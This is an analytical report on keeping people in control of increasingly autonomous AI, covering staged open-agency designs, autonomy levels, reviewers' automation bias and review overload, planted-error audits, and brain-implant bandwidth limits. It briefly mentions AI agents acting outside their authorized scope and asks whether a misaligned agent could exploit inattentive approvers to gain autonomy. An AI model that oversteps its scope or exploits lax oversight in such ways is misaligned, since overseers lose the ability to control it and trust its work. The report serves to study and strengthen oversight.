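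AI assistance may affect learners differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. Drawing a box around a polyp may teach beginners where to look, even if it leads experts to stop looking for themselves. A careful buyer would measure unassisted performance before introducing a tool and keep measuring it afterwards.

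### Whether competition turns tools into agents

A well-made tool might keep a person in control and still fall out of use because something else does the job better. Gwern's essay argues this in two parts and summarizes the argument in its title, which says that tools "want" to be agents. He means that everyone who uses or sells tools has a reason to turn them into agents.

The economic part begins with the delay that human checks cause, as in the 100-step example. Gwern adds that people generally want the result more than the advice. They use Google Maps to get somewhere, so a car that drives them there is more useful to them than a map.

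Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the human partners, some of them much weaker than grandmasters, left most of the play to the computer but still helped considerably by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. By the time Gwern wrote, the people mostly prepared openings for their machines. The middle stage is essentially the several-options design, which stopped helping in chess once the computer was good enough.

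Gwern also argues that agents have an advantage in intelligence. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments, look things up and decide how long to think about a hard question, so it should learn more than a system that only answers what people ask it. He also offers a short proof that a good enough agent can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof shows that agents can match tools on performance, given enough data to learn when acting helps, but it doesn't address whether people can control them, which was the reason for wanting a tool.

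Chess also suits his argument unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a machine can check the result without a person's help. Whether the river poster is right depends on what the volunteer wants, and she may not know that until she sees it. Competition will probably remove people fastest from tasks where a machine can check success by itself, and more slowly from tasks where the person's own judgement is part of the goal.

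Programming is in between, and Gwern's prediction looks good there. METR saw its programmers move to agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all changes saved on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied contributions to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced what would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough because AI models made them, but people who produce that much in a day are probably not directing each step.

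The companies that build AI report large effects. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a big one. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers showing that individuals' gains had lasted into May 2026, while review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. Whether people can keep up with reviewing agents' work matters even more for staged systems, where review is the main safeguard.

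METR's measurements of task length help to explain the shift. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and reports that time horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and said that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

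GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Programmers who used it had to come back every few minutes, whether or not they cared about control, because the model couldn't get much further alone. Models can now keep going for hours, so a designer who wants short cycles has to impose them and explain to users why the tool keeps stopping.

These measurements don't show that people can safely leave the work to AI. A model with a 50% success rate still fails often, and others might reject work that passes a test. Becker and colleagues noted early evidence that agents running a 2025 model often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests. People therefore still have plenty to do, but this reason for keeping them involved will weaken as the models improve.

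Gwern expects laws and fear of disasters to slow the change, but he thinks the pressure will always be there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers can't keep it a docile tool merely by wanting to. If that is right, the system behind an interface with short cycles and an undo button may still behave like an agent, and users should not assume that the interface will restrain a system much cleverer than they are.

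### Choosing a direction

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue instead that competition doesn't force technology down a single path. In their view, what gets built depends on who decides, what those people consider progress, and whether anyone else has the power to push back. They want developers to aim for "machine usefulness", meaning machines that make people more capable, an idea they trace partly to Engelbart and Licklider.

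On this view, some of the pressure to build agents comes from rules that people could change. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the American tax system favours spending on equipment and software over spending on workers, which rewards a company for replacing someone even when the machine is barely better. They propose taxing the two more equally, subsidizing technology that complements workers, and giving workers more say in how employers use technology. They cite renewable energy as a precedent, since it was expensive until public support and pressure helped to make it cheap.

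Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is a better answer to Gwern's economic point than to his point about intelligence. It shows that the market currently prefers agents partly because of policy, and a government that buys a lot of software could start to shift that preference by requiring the software to show its changes and let users undo each one separately. But solar panels became cheaper as people made more of them, and no similar process makes human judgement faster. Acemoglu and Johnson are also mainly concerned with wages, inequality and political power, so they don't have to show that people using tools could compete with superintelligence.

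How far policy can keep humans involved probably depends on how much accuracy or speed is lost by including them. A subsidy or a rule could plausibly keep a person involved when that means losing 4 points of accuracy in spotting fake reviews, or taking a fifth longer on a task. It is much harder to imagine either working against the 30,000-fold delay that full checking imposed on the faster machine in the 100-step example, especially if a rival country declined to adopt the same rule.

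## AI systems divided into stages, with people deciding between them

Requiring a person at every step, as a tool does, gets harder to justify once AI models can work alone for hours. A staged system needs a person only at its decision points, so whether it keeps people in control depends on where those points are and what people do at them.

### Drexler's open agencies

The idea of an "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *The Open Agency Model*, he divides among separate parts the work that discussions of AI risk often assign to a single agent that holds a goal, plans in private and acts on its plans.

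People write the goal as a prompt, and several generative models each produce plans for reaching it. Most of the plans are discarded, as with AI-generated pictures. Other models criticize and compare the plans to help people choose one. Agents with narrower jobs then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, with schedules and budgets. Independent monitors check the results, and their findings guide the next revision of the plan.

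Drexler thinks this eases several standard problems. An agent with a goal may resist attempts to change it, whereas a planning model responds to the next prompt. A single agent's plans may be unreadable, but the planner in an open agency has to give other parts of the system a plan they can interpret, and people can often read it too. He adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. A task with a deadline and a budget also gives an agent less reason to seek power than an open-ended goal does.

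He is dividing up roles, though, and a very capable model could fill any of them. Safety depends on the parts being independent enough to catch one another's mistakes. Critics that run on the same model as the planner, or rely on the same wrong map, may agree with it because they share its mistakes. If the planner is far cleverer than the people making the decisions, those people may only be choosing which AI to believe.

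Drexler is also vaguer about people's role than Buterin's summary suggests. He writes of human guidance and "opportunities for oversight", but he doesn't require a person's approval between every pair of stages, so a buyer offered an open agency still has to ask where people are involved. In the comments on Drexler's essay, a reader worried that consulting people at each decision would make an open agency too slow. Someone replied that AI models could do the evaluating, and that people couldn't check such large plans anyway. The first reader, who had assumed that real people would be involved, then dropped the objection.

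*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad (the pseudonym of researcher David Dalrymple), has a name similar to that of Drexler's proposal but is much more ambitious. *Open Agency Architecture*, a forum's index page, dates davidad's post to December 2022 and credits the general idea to both him and Drexler. According to *Gaia Network*, a related proposal, davidad wants to use AI just short of human-level generality to build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would train a system inside it and prove mathematically that the system keeps to broad human preferences and avoids catastrophe. In 2024 davidad called the post largely outdated, pointed readers to his later programme, Safeguarded AI, and stopped using "OAA" as a proper name. Funders should judge the two proposals separately, because davidad's relies heavily on proof, while evidence about human reviewers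 matters much more for Drexler's.

### A flood-defence plan, from goal to execution

Suppose a city of 300,000 people wants to protect itself from river flooding over the next ten years. Planning models propose defences, other models criticize them, agents organize the construction, and monitors track the results.

| Decision point | What people see | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A draft brief that marks unclear words, including whether "protect as much as possible" refers to homes or to property value | The council chooses homes, sets a budget of £200 million and forbids any plan that raises the risk for another neighbourhood |
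| Choice of plan | Four of the twelve proposed plans, the critics' objections to each, and a reason for dropping each of the other eight | The council picks upstream storage with low walls and asks for a version that spares some allotments |
| Start of work | Drawings, a £6 million contract and a list of steps that nobody could later undo | The city engineer approves a one-kilometre trial embankment but refuses to buy farmland yet |
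| Monitoring report | Sensor readings that show the embankment sinking twice as fast as forecast | The engineer stops the work and sends the findings back to the planning models |
| Operating rules | Simulations of the finished floodgates in 500 storms | The council sets the river level at which the gates close and names the people who may override them |

The most important choice, made before anyone has drawn a wall, is what "as much as possible" refers to. The best plan protects riverside offices and expensive houses if it refers to property value, but a crowded estate on low ground if it refers to homes. If the AI had made this choice by itself, every later stage could have worked perfectly and still served a goal that no person had chosen.

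By the time the council picks a plan, the critics have already shaped the result by choosing which plans it reads. Perhaps they dropped a tidal barrier because it was £60 million over budget. The council needs to know this because it might be able to find the money.

The engineer's approval is an effective check only if construction can't start without it. The agents may draft the £6 million contract, but they should not be able to sign it. Some AI agents acted outside their authorized scope in 2026, so a staged system needs technically enforced boundaries between its stages as well as instructions. The monitors also need their own access to the sensors, because if they relied on the construction agents' progress reports, those agents would in effect be assessing their own work.

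The council cannot meet while the river is rising, so it controls the floodgates by setting the rule and rehearsing it beforehand. Drexler, too, thinks that a single agent can suit jobs with fast decision cycles, such as driving, and that open agencies fit slower projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

Human decisions also add relatively little time to slow projects. If each of the five decisions takes two months, they add up to ten months, or about 8% of a ten-year project. Faster AI barely changes this, because soil still takes as long to settle under an embankment. A rival city that skipped all five decisions would gain less than a year and might build the wrong wall. The 100-step example had no such slow physical process, so human decisions accounted for more of its total time.

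### How much to leave to the machine

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this into a model of types and levels of automation. The model separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each can have its own level. A single score for the whole flood plan system would hide the fact that sensors can gather readings with almost no human help while the council still chooses the plan.

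A scale that runs from human control to full automation also implies that more of one means less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that a system can have high levels of both. The flood plan supports his view, since software can simulate thousands of storms and help the council decide whose homes to protect. But this works because the software and the council do different jobs. When the gates must close within minutes, either a person or a program makes the final decision, so that decision can't be both highly automated and under close human control.

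For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, much as with a tool.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no way to take over directly.
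- An approver is involved only when the agent gets stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but has no other control.

The same person can have different roles in one project. The council acts as a consultant when it asks for a plan that spares the allotments, and the engineer acts as an approver when construction starts. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers, and whether a misaligned agent could exploit their inattention to gain more autonomy.

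They mainly claim that autonomy is a design decision. They describe one agent, with the same model and tools, writing the same economic report at all five levels of autonomy. A developer can therefore make even a very capable agent stop and ask. Gwern's argument about tools applies here too, because competition may push developers towards the levels at which the agent asks least.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, a tester would first run the agent alone, then add human help until it passed some threshold of success. This test fits awkwardly with their main claim because it measures how much help an agent needs to finish the job. A more capable agent would therefore earn a higher level, even if its users had good reasons to want more say. A buyer who cares about human control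 would need to ask separately how much say the agent leaves them.

### Approving without reading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of checking it. A person may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. People who review an AI system's work between stages are prone to both mistakes, especially when nearly everything they see is fine.

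Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The displayed command would not have run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

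Testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a program that decides which commands to block, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more.

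Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Real users may be more careful, though nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic's records show that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

The contrast is encouraging for staged systems. A plan gives people something to disagree with, while repeated requests to run commands mainly wear down their patience. The comparison is imperfect because the agent may get plans wrong more often than commands, and people may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste. Still, it suggests that people's attention is better used on a few decisions about plans than on hundreds about commands.

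Many users had already removed the smaller decision points. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic started making the classifier the default for several groups of customers, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may well prevent accidents, and it could leave people more attention for deciding what the work is for, but it doesn't give them more say in that decision.

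Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone stops it.

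Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The company argues against rules that would make people approve every action, and its planted-command experiment supports this argument to some extent. But it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. An interruption rate also doesn't show whether people stepped in before the damage was done. This evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works, but the council can't test a flood wall that way.

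More worryingly, Anthropic also found that among customers who connect its models to their own software, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and that model tended to overestimate human involvement. If the pattern is real, people supervise agents less when the work is harder to understand.

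Agents can create decision points too. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and the most common reason it stops is to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses are a useful addition to fixed decision points but a poor replacement for them, because an agent that is confidently wrong will continue without asking.

### More work than people can check

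Even attentive reviewers fail if they have too much to review. Suppose a city's agents produce 60 proposals a day, and five officials can each check 8 properly. The backlog grows by 20 a day. The city can let the work wait, skip some checks, hurry through all of them or make the agents produce fewer proposals.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

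The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

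The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people still reviewed more of them than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The available measures of software quality hardly changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change dropped slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

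This complicates the case for human review. If reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes, such a large cut should probably have had a noticeable effect. The data can't show whether the AI reviewers caught those mistakes instead, people skipped only the safer changes, or human review never caught very much.

The result is also limited to one company with generous AI budgets. A merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once reviewing has become more lenient. Reverts miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain, so He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out that quality has suffered. The growth in bugs and incidents that *Vibe Coding* reports suggests other companies have had worse results.

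Flat revert rates are even less informative about human control. A company can ship working code that nobody there understands. It may not notice until it wants to change direction, or until the AI fails and someone has to repair the code by hand.

Other studies of code review have mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Work from people with little stake in the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members.

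AI review may not solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with developers, found no evidence that it does. Its results are correlational, however, and developers may turn to AI review because they are already overwhelmed.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A staged system could enforce this by limiting the planning models to what its reviewers can handle. This would give up some of the speed people bought the system for, which is presumably why the company in the study routed work around its reviewers.

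### Detecting an empty check

A reviewer's check is useless if the outcome would be the same without it. Approval rates can't show whether this is the case, because a reviewer who approves everything may be careless or may be receiving excellent work. Testers can distinguish the two by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

For the flood plan, an auditor might prepare proposals with deliberate errors, such as a wall height in feet where the drawing needs metres, a budget that leaves out the pumps, and a plan that moves the flood to the next neighbourhood without disclosing it. The auditor mixes these in with real proposals, rarely enough that reviewers don't learn to expect them, and makes sure that approving one has no effect. Some should arrive late in a long session, since that is when Anthropic's testers did worst. The auditor also has to count how many sound proposals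 the reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

Small tests can be misleading. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss as many as 14% of errors in the long run, because someone with that miss rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 12 of the 20 planted errors, they are catching 60%. If they find 9 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 15, so they missed about 6. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Real errors are often subtler, so the number missed is probably higher.

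People can catch errors in a piece of work without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test that resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. As a group, they must thoroughly understand its design, its implementation and how they produced it, and know the results well. They don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the industry already understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it, and repeated failures suspend the team's releases.

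The proposal is for companies that build frontier AI, several of which report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could supervise and approve the output without understanding it.

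They expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The hope is reasonable, but the experiment is thirty years old, and none of its participants had to keep up with hundreds of agents. People might also use AI to rehearse their explanations before an audit, which would defeat the purpose unless they learned the material rather than memorizing it.

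Neither test helps much unless people agree beforehand how to respond to a bad result. The council could require its reviewers to catch 18 of 20 planted errors before the construction agents get any more money, and slow down the planning models until the reviewers meet that standard. An organization without such a rule may learn that its reviewers miss most errors and hand their job to another AI, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts. That could make accidents rarer, but people would make decisions at one fewer point in the process.

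## What neural interfaces can do now, and how they would have to improve

Neural interfaces are meant to let people communicate each decision faster, whereas staged systems reduce the number of decisions people have to make. So far, researchers have mainly tested implants on paralysed people, and the best of these users can now move a cursor about as fast as someone with a mouse. That is a big medical achievement, but keeping up with AI this way would require an interface that outperforms a healthy person's hands and eyes, which is much harder to build.

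### From a firing neuron to a moving cursor

When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second, which a nearby electrode can detect. The implant company Neuralink places its N1 implant in the skull and uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the brain, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026) reports that the 64 threads carry 1,024 electrodes and that the implant sends their signals wirelessly to a computer.

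Software then has to work out what the person is trying to do. When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand left, the hand doesn't move, but neurons in her motor cortex, the region that controls movement, still fire in a characteristic pattern. Engineers ask her to attempt many known movements and train the software on the resulting patterns. The software can then use a new pattern to estimate the movement she is attempting, and the computer moves the cursor to match. Tesla Mag, which compiles Neuralink's posts, reports that participants start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

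Typing can work similarly. In one recent study, described by Smithsonian Magazine, two people attempted 30 different finger motions, and a computer turned each into a keystroke on a virtual keyboard. These devices read attempted movements, which is much more limited than reading thoughts in general. The patterns of neural activity also drift as electrodes shift and neurons change, so many research teams have had to recalibrate their software every day.

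### Sending signals into the brain

An electrode can also pass a small current into the tissue and make nearby neurons fire. Producing a sensation this way is harder than detecting a movement, for which the software only needs a pattern of activity that reliably accompanies it. Engineers need to know which neurons would produce the sensation, and each electrode affects many neurons at once.

Writing signals into the brain already helps some patients. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which stimulating the brain to create sensations of touch helped a person control a robotic arm. Doctors also treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease with devices that stimulate the brain in response to its activity. These treatments mostly correct a faulty signal or add a simple one, and none of them writes an idea into the brain.

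Attempts to restore vision show how much harder it is to write detailed information into the nervous system. One approach uses electrodes in the eye to stimulate the cells that send signals to the brain, based on images from a camera. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of this work all the patients were still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink is working on a vision implant called Blindsight. In September 2024 it received a US designation meant to speed up review, but by the end of October 2026 the company had not announced a date for a human trial.

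Jiang doubts that anyone could write a physical skill into a brain without practice. A pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of their hands, the feel of the keys and corrections learned from their own mistakes, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another's brain would not be enough. Stimulation might still speed up learning by giving better feedback. Jiang does not address whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain, which matters more for keeping up with AI.

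### Five ways to reach the brain

Getting a clearer signal usually requires more surgery.

| Device | Surgery | Signal quality | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-worn sensors | None | Poor, because the skull weakens and blurs electrical signals | Wide areas in little detail |
| Ultrasound | Little or none, depending on the design | Follows changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons | Potentially wide and deep |
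| Device in a blood vessel | A catheter through a vein, with no opening in the skull | Electrodes record through the vessel wall | Only areas near a suitable vessel |
| Film on the brain's surface | An opening in the skull | Good, but mostly the combined activity of many neurons | The surface beneath the film |
| Electrodes inside the brain | An opening in the skull and electrodes pushed into tissue | Best, since they can detect single neurons | Small patches around the electrodes |

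Head-worn sensors are the easiest to try and to stop using, but they are slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second with a headband and 4.78 to 6.37 with a mouse in the same tests.

Synchron, whose investors include Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates, is the best-known company that reaches the brain through blood vessels. Precision Neuroscience makes a surface film that has 1,024 electrodes, as many as Neuralink's implant. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the film for up to 30 days of use, so that surgeons can map brain activity. This clearance doesn't cover leaving the film in place for years. The two devices also don't necessarily record the same signals, since the film rests on top of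 the brain and Neuralink's threads go into it.

Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound to reach more neurons with less surgery, which would remove the main trade-off in the table. The company raised $252 million in seed funding, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs, is one of the investors. The funding is evidence that investors take the idea seriously, but a funder comparing routes would need to see how quickly and accurately people can communicate with the device.

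### How to count bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one square among 1,024 takes ten such questions, because each answer halves the number of squares left. A person who selects the right square has therefore sent 10 bits.

Suppose someone makes 60 selections in a minute and gets 57 right. A common scoring method subtracts the 3 wrong selections from the 57 right ones, leaving 54. At 10 bits per selection, that is 540 bits in 60 seconds, or a bit rate of 9 bits a second.

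Text needs a different calculation, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister use an estimate of about 1 bit per character. An advanced typist working at 120 words a minute, with five characters a word, produces 10 characters a second, or about 10 bits a second. The same calculation allows a rough comparison of several brain implants.

| Method | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
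|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing implant using 30 finger motions | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for its speech implant | 140 | 11.7 |

These rates ignore errors, so they overstate the performance of any device that gets many words wrong. They also depend on the task, so a buyer should ask how a company measured its bit rate. Neuralink's typing rate is 3.3 bits a second, while its best cursor scores are around 10. In a cursor test, the next target is hard to predict, so each selection carries a lot of information. Someone writing an email may use the same implant equally well but send far fewer bits.

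### What people have achieved with implants

Neuralink published its main figures in a January 2026 post, *Two Years of Telepathy*. According to Tesla Mag's summary, the company says that healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants had reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Others had typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives a slightly better result, reporting that several participants had exceeded the mouse range.

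These are the company's own claims about its best users. We can't tell from "several" of 21 participants how the typical person did, and Tesla Mag gives no error rate for the typing. The comparison with a mouse also depends on the test. Mouse users in the headband study reached only about 5 or 6 bits a second, but their scores were based on how far away and how small each target was. A fair comparison would give both groups the same task.

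Even so, progress looks real. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 Stanford study in which three participants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second using wired devices. Neuralink's implant is wireless, and people use it at home, one for up to 17 hours a day. Reuters reports that the company had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. By November, the company claimed more than 30.

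University teams have published some of the best results for speech, using software that decodes the movements a person makes when trying to talk. In 2023, Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, reached 62 words a minute. The system got about 24% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and about 9% wrong with a vocabulary of 50. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that their system got 2.5% of words wrong for a man with ALS, using the larger vocabulary. He talked at about 32 words a minute in conversations at his own pace.

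The fall in word error rate from 24% to 2.5% matters more to users than a higher speed. At 24%, roughly one word in four is wrong, and the speaker has to correct it or hope the listener can guess it. Each system had only one user, and people choose their pace for many reasons, so the better accuracy may not explain the lower speed in 2024.

The typing implant with 30 finger motions was also accurate. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The other, who had ALS and could not speak, was slower.

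In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved what the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the US. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence a company needs to apply for permission to sell a device. This one, named LINK, is for adults who are severely paralysed by ALS. It will test whether the implant is safe in the long term and whether it lets participants control digital devices by thought and become more independent.

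The approval doesn't let Neuralink sell the implant. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that participation should last about 24 months and that an FDA review could take another 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for full results from people who join in early 2027, it could not expect permission to sell the implant before 2030. Even then, the evidence would come from people with severe ALS, and a healthy person who wanted faster access to a computer would face the same surgery for a much smaller benefit.

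### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister argue that a better implant won't make people communicate much faster, because human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second. They base this figure on measurements of many activities. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits a second.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that slow fingers and voices are not the tight bottleneck. He bases this on tasks that he and Zheng found that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Players usually spend about as much time looking as solving.

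The figure of 10 bits a second is only approximate. People memorize binary digits at about 5 bits a second, while one estimate for speech in 17 languages is 39, and estimates for reading range from 28 to 45. Some of the difference comes from how researchers count the information in language. If a person's limit is 40 rather than 10, a better interface could help somewhat, but neither limit would allow the thousandfold improvement that many people imagine when they hear that an implant has a high bandwidth.

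Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". Musk has said that people need Neuralink because communicating with their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he might as well use a telephone. But in October 2026 Musk wrote that within a few years Neuralink's users would communicate faster than the fastest human speech and typing. He could be right without disproving Zheng and Meister, since they don't claim that the limit is exactly 10 bits a second.

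The first reply to these findings is that they cover only conscious tasks. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei as calling them "airtight" for such tasks, but he thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which is developing a rival implant, makes a similar argument in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions. Specifying one of ten positions takes about 3.3 bits, so tracking all 14 groups ten times a second gives about 465 bits a second.

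That calculation assumes that every joint could be in any position at any moment, regardless of the others. Real movement is much more predictable, just as English is more predictable than random letters. The reply still matters a lot for a paralysed person who wants to walk or play the piano, but less for someone choosing between two plans, because moving every joint independently would not help them choose.

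Paradromics also points out that an implant may need to record a great deal to find a small amount of useful information, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. Jiang agrees that recovering a slow decision from noisy brain activity may take far richer recordings. This is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, but richer recordings mainly make the decision easier to detect, and the person still has to make it. In its own benchmark, Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The bit rate measures how much information the device can extract, and Paradromics warns that the result doesn't carry over directly to other uses.

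Jiang objects more cautiously that existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, though nobody has measured one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that engineering may never get past the limit, but also that nobody knows why the limit exists.

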